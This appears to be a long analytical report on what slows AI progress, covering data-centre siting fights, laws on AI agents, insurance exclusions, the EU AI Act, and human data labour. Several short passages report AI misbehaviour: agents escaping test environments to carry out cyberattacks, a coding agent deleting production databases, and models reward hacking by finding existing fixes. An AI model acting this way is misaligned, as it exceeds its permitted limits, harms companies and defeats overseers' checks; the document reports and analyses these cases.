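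Lawsuits are more likely to save projects that already have permits than to make towns accept new ones. A small town may still back down because it can't afford the legal costs. In Texas, where counties have little power over land use, the threat of lawsuits has made it harder to slow projects, according to *Rural North Texas counties trying to regulate data centers face legal threats* (Arauz Peña, 2026). Gibraltar, Michigan, faces a developer's lawsuit over its one-year moratorium, which is holding up a proposed 100-megawatt data centre on a former steelworks site (Allnutt, 2026, *Gibraltar faces data center developer lawsuit after city passes moratorium*).

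### Paying, redesigning and making promises

Paying for grid upgrades is the most obvious concession developers can make, and they can easily afford it. Some states now want to require it. According to Data Center Watch, South Dakota passed two laws in 2026 requiring large data centres to cover infrastructure costs. Hoodline (2026) reported that in June Governor Abbott asked Texas regulators to make developers pay the full cost of their connections and supply some of their own power.

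There is little sign that promises to pay have calmed the opposition. Eight months after the technology companies' White House pledge, voters sided against data centres almost everywhere they had the chance. The pledge may have prevented more refusals, but nobody has compared towns that received such offers with similar towns that didn't. An enforceable law would at least address the concerns of residents who doubt that a company will keep its word.

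In the few cases available, developers have had more success when they changed the project. Tract found another location and won the mayor's support before announcing it, and DC Blox moved its building away from homes. Both changes addressed objections to a particular site.

A community benefit agreement is a contract in which a developer promises money, jobs or limits on noise and water use in return for local support. It is more convincing than a press release if residents can enforce it, but it doesn't guarantee the next council's support. In December 2023, King George County, Virginia, approved a $6 billion Amazon project with a performance agreement and a tax break, but a newly elected board soon voted to renegotiate. The board asked for better infrastructure and wider buffers, and considered returning over 500 acres to agricultural zoning.

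The industry has also tried to change who makes the decisions. Groups linked to Leading the Future, a political fund whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent millions of dollars on the 2026 elections. Ruddock finds that this spending achieved little.

### Going over the town's head

Developers can avoid some local refusals by building on federal land, where county zoning has much less force. In July 2025, the Department of Energy chose four of its sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Savannah River in South Carolina, for AI data centres and power plants. Developers there still need water, equipment and usually state air permits, and most need a grid connection. The four sites could host several gigawatts, but they can't replace the land overseen by thousands of local governments.

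A state can go further and take the decision away from towns. Michigan did this in 2023 for large wind and solar farms, whose developers can now apply to the state's utility commission if local rules are too restrictive. Congress could also pass a national siting law, like the one that lets builders of federally approved interstate gas pipelines acquire land over local objections. But politicians would have to use these powers for an industry that most Americans don't want nearby. In November 2026, some leading House Democrats were instead urging a national moratorium.

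In December 2021, the council of Zeewolde, a Dutch town east of Amsterdam, approved a 166-hectare Meta data centre that would have been the country's largest. National politicians objected to its use of land and power, and in February 2022 the government froze new permits for data centres larger than 10 hectares with a connection of at least 70 megawatts. The next month, a local party that opposed the project won the town's election, and Meta abandoned the plan that summer. The government later made its restrictions permanent but still allowed very large data centres in two northern areas.

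## Do rules on AI agents slow AI progress?

Rules keep AI agents out of some kinds of work, but there is little sign so far that the rules slow improvements in AI models. Writing software, one of the biggest uses of agents, needs few outside permissions, and the labs' own research needs even fewer. That could change if governments regulate how labs use AI to build AI, as Anthropic's chief executive proposed in November 2026.

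### What an agent needs permission to do

A chatbot only has to write text to recommend a flight, but an agent that books the flight has to log in to the traveller's account, pay, accept the airline's terms and make choices the traveller may regret. Each step affects someone else's property or rights, so older laws already apply to it.

| Step | What the agent needs | Law that applies |
|---|---|---|
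| Log in | The user's account and the website's consent | Anti-hacking law, terms of service |
| Pay | Card or bank details | Rules on unauthorised payments |
| Sign | Power to accept terms for the user | Contract and electronic-signature law |
| Act | Authority to do the task itself | Liability, professional licences, duties of human oversight |

Signing contracts causes the least trouble. Under a model law that 49 American states have adopted, software can form a binding contract without a person reviewing it. The rules on payment are less clear. Federal rules limit what people lose when a thief uses their debit card, but people who willingly hand over the card are usually responsible for what the other person spends. Regulators wrote those rules before agents existed, and it is unclear how the rules apply when an agent misreads an instruction and buys the wrong thing.

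### Amazon's fight over shopping agents

The main American case on access to websites concerns Comet, a web browser made by the start-up Perplexity, which has an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find a product, it sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions on where to go next. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the browser itself runs on the user's computer, and this detail largely decided the appeal.

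Before Comet's launch, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's agents couldn't use the store. Perplexity went ahead, and chose not to label the Assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district judge, who had indicated the decision was close, ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of Amazon accounts.

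On 4 August, in the Ninth Circuit's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), three appeal judges cancelled that order. The federal law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges held that an agent is a tool and can't be the "whoever". They decided that the user, not Perplexity, had used the tool to access Amazon's computers, because Perplexity's servers exchanged information only with the user's browser. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make criminals of ordinary shoppers who had helped the agent get in.

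The ruling is narrow. The Ninth Circuit left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, and whether a developer with more control over its agent would count as accessing the site. Some agents browse from the developer's own servers, so a court could treat them differently. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) describes the protection for developers as only potential.

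The decision also left Amazon free to ban agents through its terms of service. The appeals court rejected another request from Amazon on 10 September, as reported in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), and the company then turned to contract law. On 20 September it began blocking Meta's new assistant, Muse, and told customers in a message that an unauthorised agent breached the conditions they had agreed to.

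The next day Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). The accusation could matter because the judges had limited their ruling to the facts in front of them. The case is now back in the district court.

Amazon objects that Meta's AI assistant, Muse, doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can't see passwords. Amazon also has a commercial motive, since it launched its own AI agents in 2025. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) describes the dispute as part of a wider fight over who controls the relationship with the customer. Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents too, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent*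 (2026).

A company that can detect an agent on its website can block it without going to court, so Perplexity's win hasn't opened Amazon to agents in general. The effect on AI progress is probably small as long as the dispute is about shopping, because it mainly decides whose agent does the buying. The effect would be larger if banks, airlines and makers of office software also blocked agents, since an agent that does a whole job has to work across many companies' systems. Trade groups for airlines, retailers and news publishers filed briefs in the case.

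### Who pays when an agent makes a mistake?

*When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) reports that a coding agent deleted the production databases of a company called PocketOS in April 2026. A company that uses an agent is usually responsible to its own customers for what the agent does. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Whether the company can recover the money from the agent's developer depends mostly on their contract, and software contracts usually cap what the developer owes.

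Companies buy insurance for such losses, but it is becoming less certain that their policies will pay. Ordinary policies used to cover AI mistakes because nothing in them said otherwise, an arrangement that lawyers call "silent AI", as Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, explains. In January 2026 ISO, which drafts the standard forms that most American insurers use for general liability, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three of them:

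- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation.
- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage caused by a company's products or finished work.

The exclusions cover anything "arising out of" a trained model that can create text, images, audio, video or code. This wording could cover almost every current agent, and perhaps even a faulty machine part if an engineer used a language model to help design it. Lyons expects a new generation of disputes over its meaning.

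It isn't clear how many policies now contain these exclusions. A lawyer told Jergler in August that insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use them, which she took as a sign that insurers would soon adopt them. By November the exclusions were spreading through both general and professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

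Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that insurers that cover cyberattacks have mostly kept AI in their policies and clarified the wording. But these policies usually pay after a security event such as a break-in, and an agent that deletes its own company's database may not have broken into anything. Insurers also have few past claims to base prices on. They worry that one widely used model could make the same mistake at many companies at once, leaving them with thousands of claims.

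Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL sell specialist cover for some AI-specific risks, and the start-up Harbor has raised $10 million to monitor companies' agents, block bad decisions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Harbor's funding is tiny next to the global cyber insurance market, which was worth nearly $15 billion in 2025. For now, the exclusions probably make agents more expensive to use without stopping large companies, which can bear a loss themselves, but a small firm has less choice if its client insists on insurance.

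### Human oversight in the European Union

The EU's AI Act places heavy duties on those who provide or use AI systems for purposes it classes as high-risk. These include hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Providers must design high-risk systems so that a person can understand their limits, override their decisions and stop them. Organisations that use the systems must assign competent people to do this. An agent that ranks job applicants would be high-risk, but one that only books rooms for the interviews generally wouldn't.

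Most high-risk systems don't need a person to approve every decision, so the time an agent saves depends on how much checking the organisation decides is necessary. Suppose a recruiter spends ten minutes on each application and an agent does the same work in seconds. If the recruiter then spends two minutes checking each result, the company still saves about 80 percent of the time. If checking takes eight minutes, the company saves only about 20 percent and may not bother with the agent.

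These duties aren't in force yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an EU regulation amending the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* gives the dates of the amendment, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start dates for the duties.

| Type of high-risk system | Original start | New start |
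|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone, such as software for hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Part of a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Act's oversight duties therefore can't be a major cause of any slow adoption in 2026, although some companies may have held back in anticipation of them. Other parts of the Act already apply. National authorities could start to enforce those parts from 2 August 2026, once member states had set up the authorities, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026).

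The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish detailed instructions on how to comply. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that it only postpones the problem, because the requirements for high-risk systems are still excessive. Standards should clarify what companies have to do, but complying may still be expensive.

### Work that needs a licence

The law usually allows only people who have trained and passed exams to practise medicine, so software can't qualify. An agent can draft a prescription, but a licensed professional normally has to approve it. The number of prescriptions therefore still depends on how many doctors are available to sign them, however much the model improves.

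US states differ on what AI may do in health care. In August 2025, Illinois banned AI from providing therapy, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation, although licensed therapists may still use it for administrative work. In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which software from the start-up Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions without a doctor approving each one. The pilot covered about 190 common drugs, and doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each class. Utah's permission applies to one company and this limited task, not to AI practising medicine in general.

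Finance is often easier for agents because a company can hold the licence. Automated investment services have operated in the United States for over a decade by registering as investment advisers. The company is responsible for the advice, whether a person or a program produces it.

### Laws on the developers themselves

American states have also passed laws on frontier labs, but these mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent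 audits, which begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

None of these duties makes a lab wait for approval before it trains a model. The penalties are also small. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, an amount Anthropic spends on compute every 13 minutes at its rate in the third quarter of 2026.

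Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed much stronger legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Labs would have to accept outside testing, and the government could block risky training. A lab that developed a much stronger model would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would use regulation to protect the leading companies.

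The wait would delay progress by less than 60 to 90 days, because the lab could keep working with its older model. Suppose the new model would make research 1.5 times as fast. In 60 days with the old model, the lab would do work that would have taken 40 days with the new one, so it would lose 20 days. More generally, if *W* is the length of the wait and *r* is how many times faster research would go with the new model:

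delay = *W* × (1 − 1/*r*)

A 90-day wait would set a lab back 30 days if *r* is 1.5, and 45 days if *r* is 2. At an *r* of 1.5, the lab would lose 20 to 30 days a year with one such model a year, and 60 to 90 days with three. The rule, which is only a proposal for now, would therefore slow progress most when AI was speeding up research most, which is presumably the intention.

### How slower deployment could slow progress

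Rules on the use of agents could slow the development of better models indirectly, in three steps:

1. Labs sell less agent work and earn less money.
2. They have less to spend on compute.
3. Their agents do fewer real tasks, so the labs learn less about where they fail.

The first step is plausible, but the revenue figures show no obvious sign of it. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that the company's annualised revenue had grown from $2 billion in 2023 to $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025. In April 2026, Anthropic reported annualised revenue above $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. Revenue might have grown even faster without legal obstacles, and these totals can't show by how much. But Anthropic's revenue more than tripled in a few months, which suggests that there is plenty of work its models are allowed to do.

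Revenue and compute rise together. Friar reported that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, roughly tripling each year, as its revenue did. Revenue helps pay for compute, and a lab with more compute can also serve more customers. Investors pay for some of the compute too, so a fall in revenue needn't cause an equal fall in spending.

Fast growth makes a modest loss of revenue less important. If rules permanently cut a lab's compute by a share *s*, and its compute grows *g*-fold a year, the lab reaches any given amount later by:

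delay in years = ln(1/(1 − *s*)) ÷ ln(*g*)

If a lab's compute grows fourfold a year, losing 10 percent of it delays the lab by about four weeks, and losing 30 percent by about three months. Rules would do much more damage if they also reduced the growth rate. That could happen if investors concluded that agents would never be allowed into large parts of the economy and cut their funding in advance.

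The third step, learning from use, is the hardest to measure. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, so labs have plenty of ordinary conversations to learn from. They have much less access to records of long tasks in hospitals and banks, partly because the rules there are strict and partly because labs' contracts with business customers usually rule out training on those customers' data by default. Developers build copies of popular websites for agents to practise on. An agent can learn to shop this way without access to Amazon, though a copy won't contain every problem that real customers run into.

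### Agents inside the labs

A lab that uses agents for its own research avoids most of these rules. It owns the code and the computers, so the agent doesn't need permission from outside websites. Writing machine-learning code isn't a high-risk use under the EU's AI Act, which also exempts systems developed solely for scientific research. If an agent ruins an experiment, the lab usually bears the loss.

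This exemption weakens the link between deployment rules and AI progress, because help from AI agents is one of the main ways research might speed up. If a country banned agents from every bank and hospital, the ban would affect experiments at Anthropic only indirectly, through the company's revenue and the data it gets from customers.

A lab's internal use of AI can still harm outsiders. Claims Journal reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in 2026 that their agents had escaped controlled test environments and carried out cyberattacks on companies without direct human instruction. Nobody reported damage. California already requires the largest labs to send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but Amodei's waiting period would go further by limiting that use.

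### What else holds companies back

Survey results differ on how much regulation matters, partly because the respondents differ. In January 2025, the consultancy Deloitte reported that the business leaders it surveyed named regulatory compliance more often than any other barrier to using generative AI. The share naming it was 38 percent, up from 28 percent about a year earlier.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan et al., 2025), based on a survey of 306 practitioners and 20 case studies, found that reliability was the biggest challenge in developing agents. It also found that 68 percent of agents in use took at most ten steps before a person had to step in. Companies could be limiting agents this way partly because they fear liability, but they would also want a person to check an agent that often made mistakes, even if no law required it.

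Many companies also haven't reorganised their work to make use of agents. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 23 percent of respondents said their organisation was expanding its use of agents somewhere in the business, and another 39 percent said theirs was still experimenting. No more than 10 percent reported expanding use in any single function, such as finance or marketing. A new agent may need access to old databases, new approval procedures and staff who know when to distrust it. Arranging these takes time even without special rules.

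None of these surveys isolates the effect of law. To do that, researchers would need to compare similar companies doing similar work under different rules. The EU's new dates will allow one such comparison, because from December 2027 the oversight duties will apply to software that ranks job applicants but not to most software that writes marketing copy. If use of the ranking software stalls in Europe but keeps growing in the United States, while use of the marketing software grows in both, the Act is the likely cause of the stall.

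The surveys also predate the large gains in agents' abilities in 2026. When an agent fails at half of its tasks, permission to work unsupervised is of little use. As agents become more reliable, unclear liability and licensing rules could replace technical failure as the main obstacle. The small effect of regulation so far is therefore a weak guide to its effect in 2028.

### Could rules speed adoption up?

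Clear rules could also help agents spread. A company may accept a known cost but refuse a risk it can't estimate. In the 1970s, American law limited a cardholder's loss from a stolen credit card to $50, which made it safer to carry one and gave banks a reason to prevent fraud. A similar rule for agents could say when the user, the developer or the website pays for a mistaken purchase. Bengio and colleagues warn that malfunctions can erode trust and impede adoption, so rules that prevent some of those failures could increase demand.

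Insurance offers a closer precedent. Lyons recounts that insurers started to exclude hacking losses from ordinary policies about twenty years ago, and a large market in separate cyber insurance followed. An exclusion can be the first step towards a policy that covers the risk at a known price. Utah's prescription pilot also fits this argument. Doctronic obtained malpractice insurance for its software, and an insurer can price that risk more easily when the state has specified which drugs the software may renew and when a doctor has to check.

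But clear rules help only if they leave agents something useful to do. Illinois's ban on AI therapy leaves no product for anyone to be liable for, and Amazon's terms clearly bar Muse. Clear rules are most likely to speed adoption where companies already want to use agents and mainly disagree about who should bear the losses, as with payments and ordinary business software. In medicine, agents will spread faster only if the rules also let a doctor supervise far more decisions than a doctor could make alone.

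## Is human data labour a bottleneck?

Human data labour slows AI progress in some specialised fields, but there is little sign that it has limited AI growth overall. Developers can find plenty of people for general labelling, but they have more trouble getting tasks that are hard enough to teach a leading model something new and that a computer can grade reliably. Public text may also run short, though probably not before about 2030.

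### What data workers make

| Product | Sample task | How the developer uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Mark whether a passage describes violence, and what kind | Trains a filter to catch such text |
| Rankings | Put four answers to a medical question in order, best first | Trains a model to predict which answers people prefer |
| Expert solutions | Value a small company and write out each step | Trains the model to imitate the expert |
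| Grading rubrics | List ten points that a good review of a lease must cover | Lets another model score the answers |
| Simulated workplaces | Build a copy of a spreadsheet program and ask for revenue by region | Lets an agent practise, with a program to check the result |

Early chatbots needed surprisingly few workers. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

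1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI's existing model, GPT-3, learned to imitate them. This dataset had about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt. From rankings on 33,000 prompts, a second model, called the reward model, learned to predict which answer they would prefer.
3. The first model practised on another 31,000 prompts. The reward model scored its answers, so this step needed no new human labels.

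Steps two and three are called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The reward model can score any number of answers, so 40 people could influence a large amount of training. The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

People's judgements are also inconsistent. For *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI model that looked up answers on the web, 56 contractors wrote and compared answers. When two contractors judged the same comparison, they agreed only 73 percent of the time. Five of the contractors supplied about half of the data.

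Simulated workplaces, which the industry calls RL environments, are newer. The environment is the software in which an agent acts, and each task adds an instruction and a grader. Companies have built copies of Slack, Salesforce and Gmail, according to SemiAnalysis. One copied spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks. In a typical coding task, the agent gets a program with a bug, and the grader runs tests to check whether the agent fixed it.

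### The market in late 2026

Data companies sell about $7 billion of training data a year, according to willdepue's *A Stargate for Data*. That excludes data AI labs produce themselves. Surge AI, Scale AI and Mercor are among the largest sellers. They recruit workers, mostly as freelancers, and check their work.

Surge had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2024 and Scale had $870 million, according to PYMNTS's *Surge AI Reportedly Targeting $1 Billion in First-Ever Fundraise*. *Edwin Chen's Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026) puts Surge's 2025 revenue at $1.4 billion. Mercor, which began as a recruitment service in 2023, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to a financial document obtained by The Information and summarised in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026). About two thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to its contractors, so the company keeps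 roughly $200 million of the $614 million.

Mercor raised $750 million in November at a valuation of $20 billion. Its chief executive writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that more than five million experts in its network are getting paid to train models. Most of them can't be earning much, since Mercor's contractors received about $410 million in the first half of the year, or $82 for each person in the network. In October 2025 the company said its average pay was more than $85 an hour. At $85, the $410 million would pay for 4.8 million hours, the work of about 4,600 people employed full time for those six months.

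Pay depends heavily on skill and country, as these figures from Mercor and press reports show.

| Work | Pay per hour |
|---|---|
| Labelling violent and sexual text for OpenAI in Kenya, 2021–22 | $1.32–2 |
| General tasks for Meta through Mercor, 2025 | $21, later $16 |
| Rating Google's AI answers through the contractor GlobalLogic, 2025 | $18–32 |
| Average across Mercor's experts, 2025 | Over $85 |

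The data companies depend on very few customers, which is risky. Model developers supply about 91 percent of Mercor's revenue, and Sacra's *Surge AI* attributes most of Surge's growth to around 12 labs. In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale. OpenAI then stopped using Scale because a competitor owned so much of it, according to TBPN Digest's *Bootstrapped Surge AI quietly surpassed Scale AI with $1B+ revenue* (2025).

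Mercor is looking for other buyers. It expects model developers to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, with most of the rest coming from AI start-ups and large companies that want to test or train their own models. It also plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and is seeking Chinese AI developers as customers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

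### Does data cost more than compute?

*Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* (Zhu and Kang, 2025) estimates that data labelling cost 3.1 times as much as compute in 2024. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* seems to contradict this estimate, finding that Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, each spent more on compute than on everything else combined.

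| $ million | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Compute for users | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Everything else | 2,900 | 134 | 120 |
| Compute as a share of the total | 70% | 57% | 62% |

The two estimates differ mainly in which compute they include. Zhu and Kang added up the revenue of the main data companies and compared it with the cost of the final training runs of six leading models. They left out the cost of experiments, failed runs and the compute used to serve customers. Labs also buy data for experiments, so the comparison is between nearly all of the spending on data and a small part of the spending on compute.

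Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* makes it possible to correct for this roughly. Final runs took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and 22.6 percent of MiniMax's. If final runs were between 9.6 and 22.6 percent of the total across the industry, data would have cost:

- 3.1 × 0.096 ≈ 0.3 times as much as research compute, or
- 3.1 × 0.226 ≈ 0.7 times as much.

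Even these ratios are probably too high, because the data companies had customers other than the developers of those six models. Surge and Scale together had revenue of about $1.9 billion in 2024, while OpenAI alone spent $5 billion on research compute.

Zhu and Kang also give the example of MiniMax-M1, a model whose final reinforcement learning cost about $500,000 in compute. It used around 140,000 training samples, which would have cost $14 million if people had labelled them at $100 each. But the $100 is an assumption, and many of the samples may have cost far less. Even the full $14 million would be only a tenth of what MiniMax spent on research compute in the first nine months of 2025.

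Their estimate that labelling costs rose 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, mostly because of Mercor's growth, is harder to believe. An 88-fold rise to $1.9 billion implies costs of only about $22 million in 2023, far less than Scale alone was already earning.

By late 2026, spending on compute far exceeded spending on data. The $7 billion market for data is less than a fifth of what Anthropic alone would spend on compute in a year at its third-quarter rate. But data's small share of the budget doesn't prove that it is plentiful. Electricity is also a small part of the cost of AI computing, and developers still have to wait for it.

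### Why good tasks are hard to get

Barber and Denain gathered views from 18 people at AI labs and companies that build RL environments, and heard that quality control was the main difficulty. One founder told them that "finding the experts isn't that hard". Managing them is harder, because someone has to check each task and make sure contractors aren't asking a chatbot to write it.

Labs can afford to pay well for good tasks. Most cost between $200 and $2,000, and a few complex software tasks cost $20,000. A copy of a simple website costs around $20,000, and a good copy of a program like Slack can cost $300,000. In 2025, Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At the usual prices, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks.

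Bad tasks waste compute, as Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue with a simple estimate. Suppose a model makes 64 attempts at a task, each attempt produces 500,000 tokens, and a million tokens cost $15:

64 × 0.5 × $15 = $480

If the lab reuses the task five times, the compute costs $2,400, so saving a few hundred dollars on the task makes little sense. Erdil and colleagues sell RL environments, which gives them a reason to favour expensive ones. They also base the compute cost on the price customers pay for tokens, which includes a profit. If the compute costs a third of that, the figure falls to $800, and their argument against very cheap tasks still holds.

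A task is useful only while the model sometimes succeeds at it. Many training methods compare several attempts at the same task and reinforce whatever the successful ones did. If all the attempts fail, or all succeed, the model learns nothing from the comparison. For a model that makes *n* attempts and succeeds at a share *p* of them on average, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

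A model that attempts a task 64 times has a 73 percent chance of succeeding at least once if its success rate is 2 percent, but only a 6 percent chance if its rate is 0.1 percent. Labs therefore tend to want tasks that a model solves at least 2 or 3 percent of the time. They may replace a task with a harder one once the model solves it about 70 percent of the time.

Better models therefore make existing tasks obsolete, and new ones take more skill to write. If a task takes an expert eight hours at $85 an hour, solving it costs $680. A second expert may have to solve it without seeing the answer, to show that it can be solved, which brings the cost to $1,360, excluding the work of writing the grader. If the tasks that challenge models double in length every five months, like the time horizons discussed earlier, the cost per task would rise about fivefold a year. Some short tasks are also very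 hard for models, so the real increase may be smaller.

Narrow specialists are harder to recruit than general labellers because there are few of them and they already have well-paid work. Suppose a field has 2,000 experts worldwide and 2 percent of them, or 40 people, agree to help for five hours a week. If each task takes 20 hours to write and check, the group produces only ten tasks a week. Higher pay could persuade more specialists to take part, but training a new one takes years, whereas a general labeller can often start after a short test.

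The available data fits this difference between fields. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* finds usable tests for 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics, but for only 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations. Mercor sells such tests, and a missing public test doesn't prove that labs lack private training data. But public data is also much richer for software than for most other work. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* counts 28 million public code repositories, which record both the finished programs and how programmers fixed their mistakes.

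willdepue goes further and calls data the binding constraint on automating the economy. On this view, models would be as good at accounting or law as they are at programming if they had equally good data. That is plausible, but it's hard to separate from the fact that a computer can check code far more easily than legal advice. Labs might also find methods that need fewer examples.

Mercor's accounts don't suggest a severe general shortage of experts either. Its gross margin rose from about 27 percent in 2025 to 33 percent in the second quarter of 2026. If experts had become very hard to find, contractors would probably have taken a larger share of Mercor's revenue, unless a change in what it sells hid the effect.

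### Can machines replace the workers?

AI models can do some of the ranking. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic described in 2022, a model compares two answers against a written list of principles and chooses the less harmful one. This is far cheaper than asking people, but the ranking model may miss the same mistakes as the model it grades. Developers still need people to write the principles and check the results.

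Rubrics let a lab reuse an expert's work. If an expert earns $85 an hour and writes a rubric in three hours, the lab pays $255. If the lab then uses the rubric to grade 64 attempts in each of five training runs, the expert's work costs about 80 cents per answer. But a rubric rewards only what its author thought of. A model graded on a ten-point rubric about a lease may learn to mention all ten points without understanding which of them matter to the tenant.

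Training AI on mathematics and code takes fewer human graders because software can often check the result, by comparing a number with the known answer or running tests on the code. Automatic checking made reinforcement learning practical on a large scale, but people still have to find suitable problems and make sure the checks work.

Models can also find ways to score well without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. In some coding tasks, a model can look up a later version of the program that already contains the fix. Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a task, and one founder said that achieving it took many rounds of checking. Code can also pass every test and still be hard for another programmer to maintain. Many office tasks are even harder to check. One founder also said that mathematics problems are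 easy to produce but improve other abilities less.

Synthetic data, which models generate, is more useful for the first stage of training. A common method is to have a model rewrite a web page as a tutorial or a list of questions and answers. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trained models on different mixtures of original and rewritten text, and counted the compute needed for the rewriting. In their tests on general text, the best share of rewritten text grew from under 10 percent for very small training runs to 32 percent for a run of 10^22 operations.

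They also tested whether a model can become better than the one that rewrote its training text, and found that it can, at least in part. The model trained on 32 percent rewritten text predicted 10 of 16 kinds of text better than its rewriter did, with about a tenth of the rewriter's training compute. In a separate experiment with a fixed supply of original text, models trained partly on rewrites by a model of their own size beat the best models trained only on the originals.

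These experiments make it less likely that there is a hard limit on learning from synthetic text. But they were small, and the largest used about a ten-thousandth of the compute of a recent leading model. The model that rewrote the text also stayed well ahead on programming languages, partly because its own training data contained much more code. Rewriting a document can make it easier to learn from, but it can't add knowledge that was never written down, such as a hospital's informal routines.

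### Is the text running out?

Most of what a language model learns comes from text that people wrote for other reasons. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated how much of it there is, and updated their figures in 2024. They multiplied the number of web pages in Google's index by the average amount of text on each:

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes × ¼ token per byte ≈ 440 trillion tokens

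Allowing for the uncertainty in each number gives a median estimate of 510 trillion tokens of web text, with a 95 percent range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Only 10 to 40 percent of that text is good enough to train on. But developers can train on the same text several times, which Villalobos and colleagues treat as equivalent to having up to five times as much data. These two adjustments give an effective stock of around 400 trillion tokens.

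The largest training datasets had about 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would grow 40-fold, to the size of the whole stock, in about 4.2 years. Villalobos and colleagues therefore expected developers to use the whole stock by 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032.

Training runs have since grown more slowly than that forecast assumed. Using the whole stock would take about 5 × 10^28 operations, while most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26. For a model trained at the same ratio of text to model size, the amount of text needed grows with the square root of compute:

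400 trillion × √(10^26 ÷ (5 × 10^28)) ≈ 18 trillion tokens

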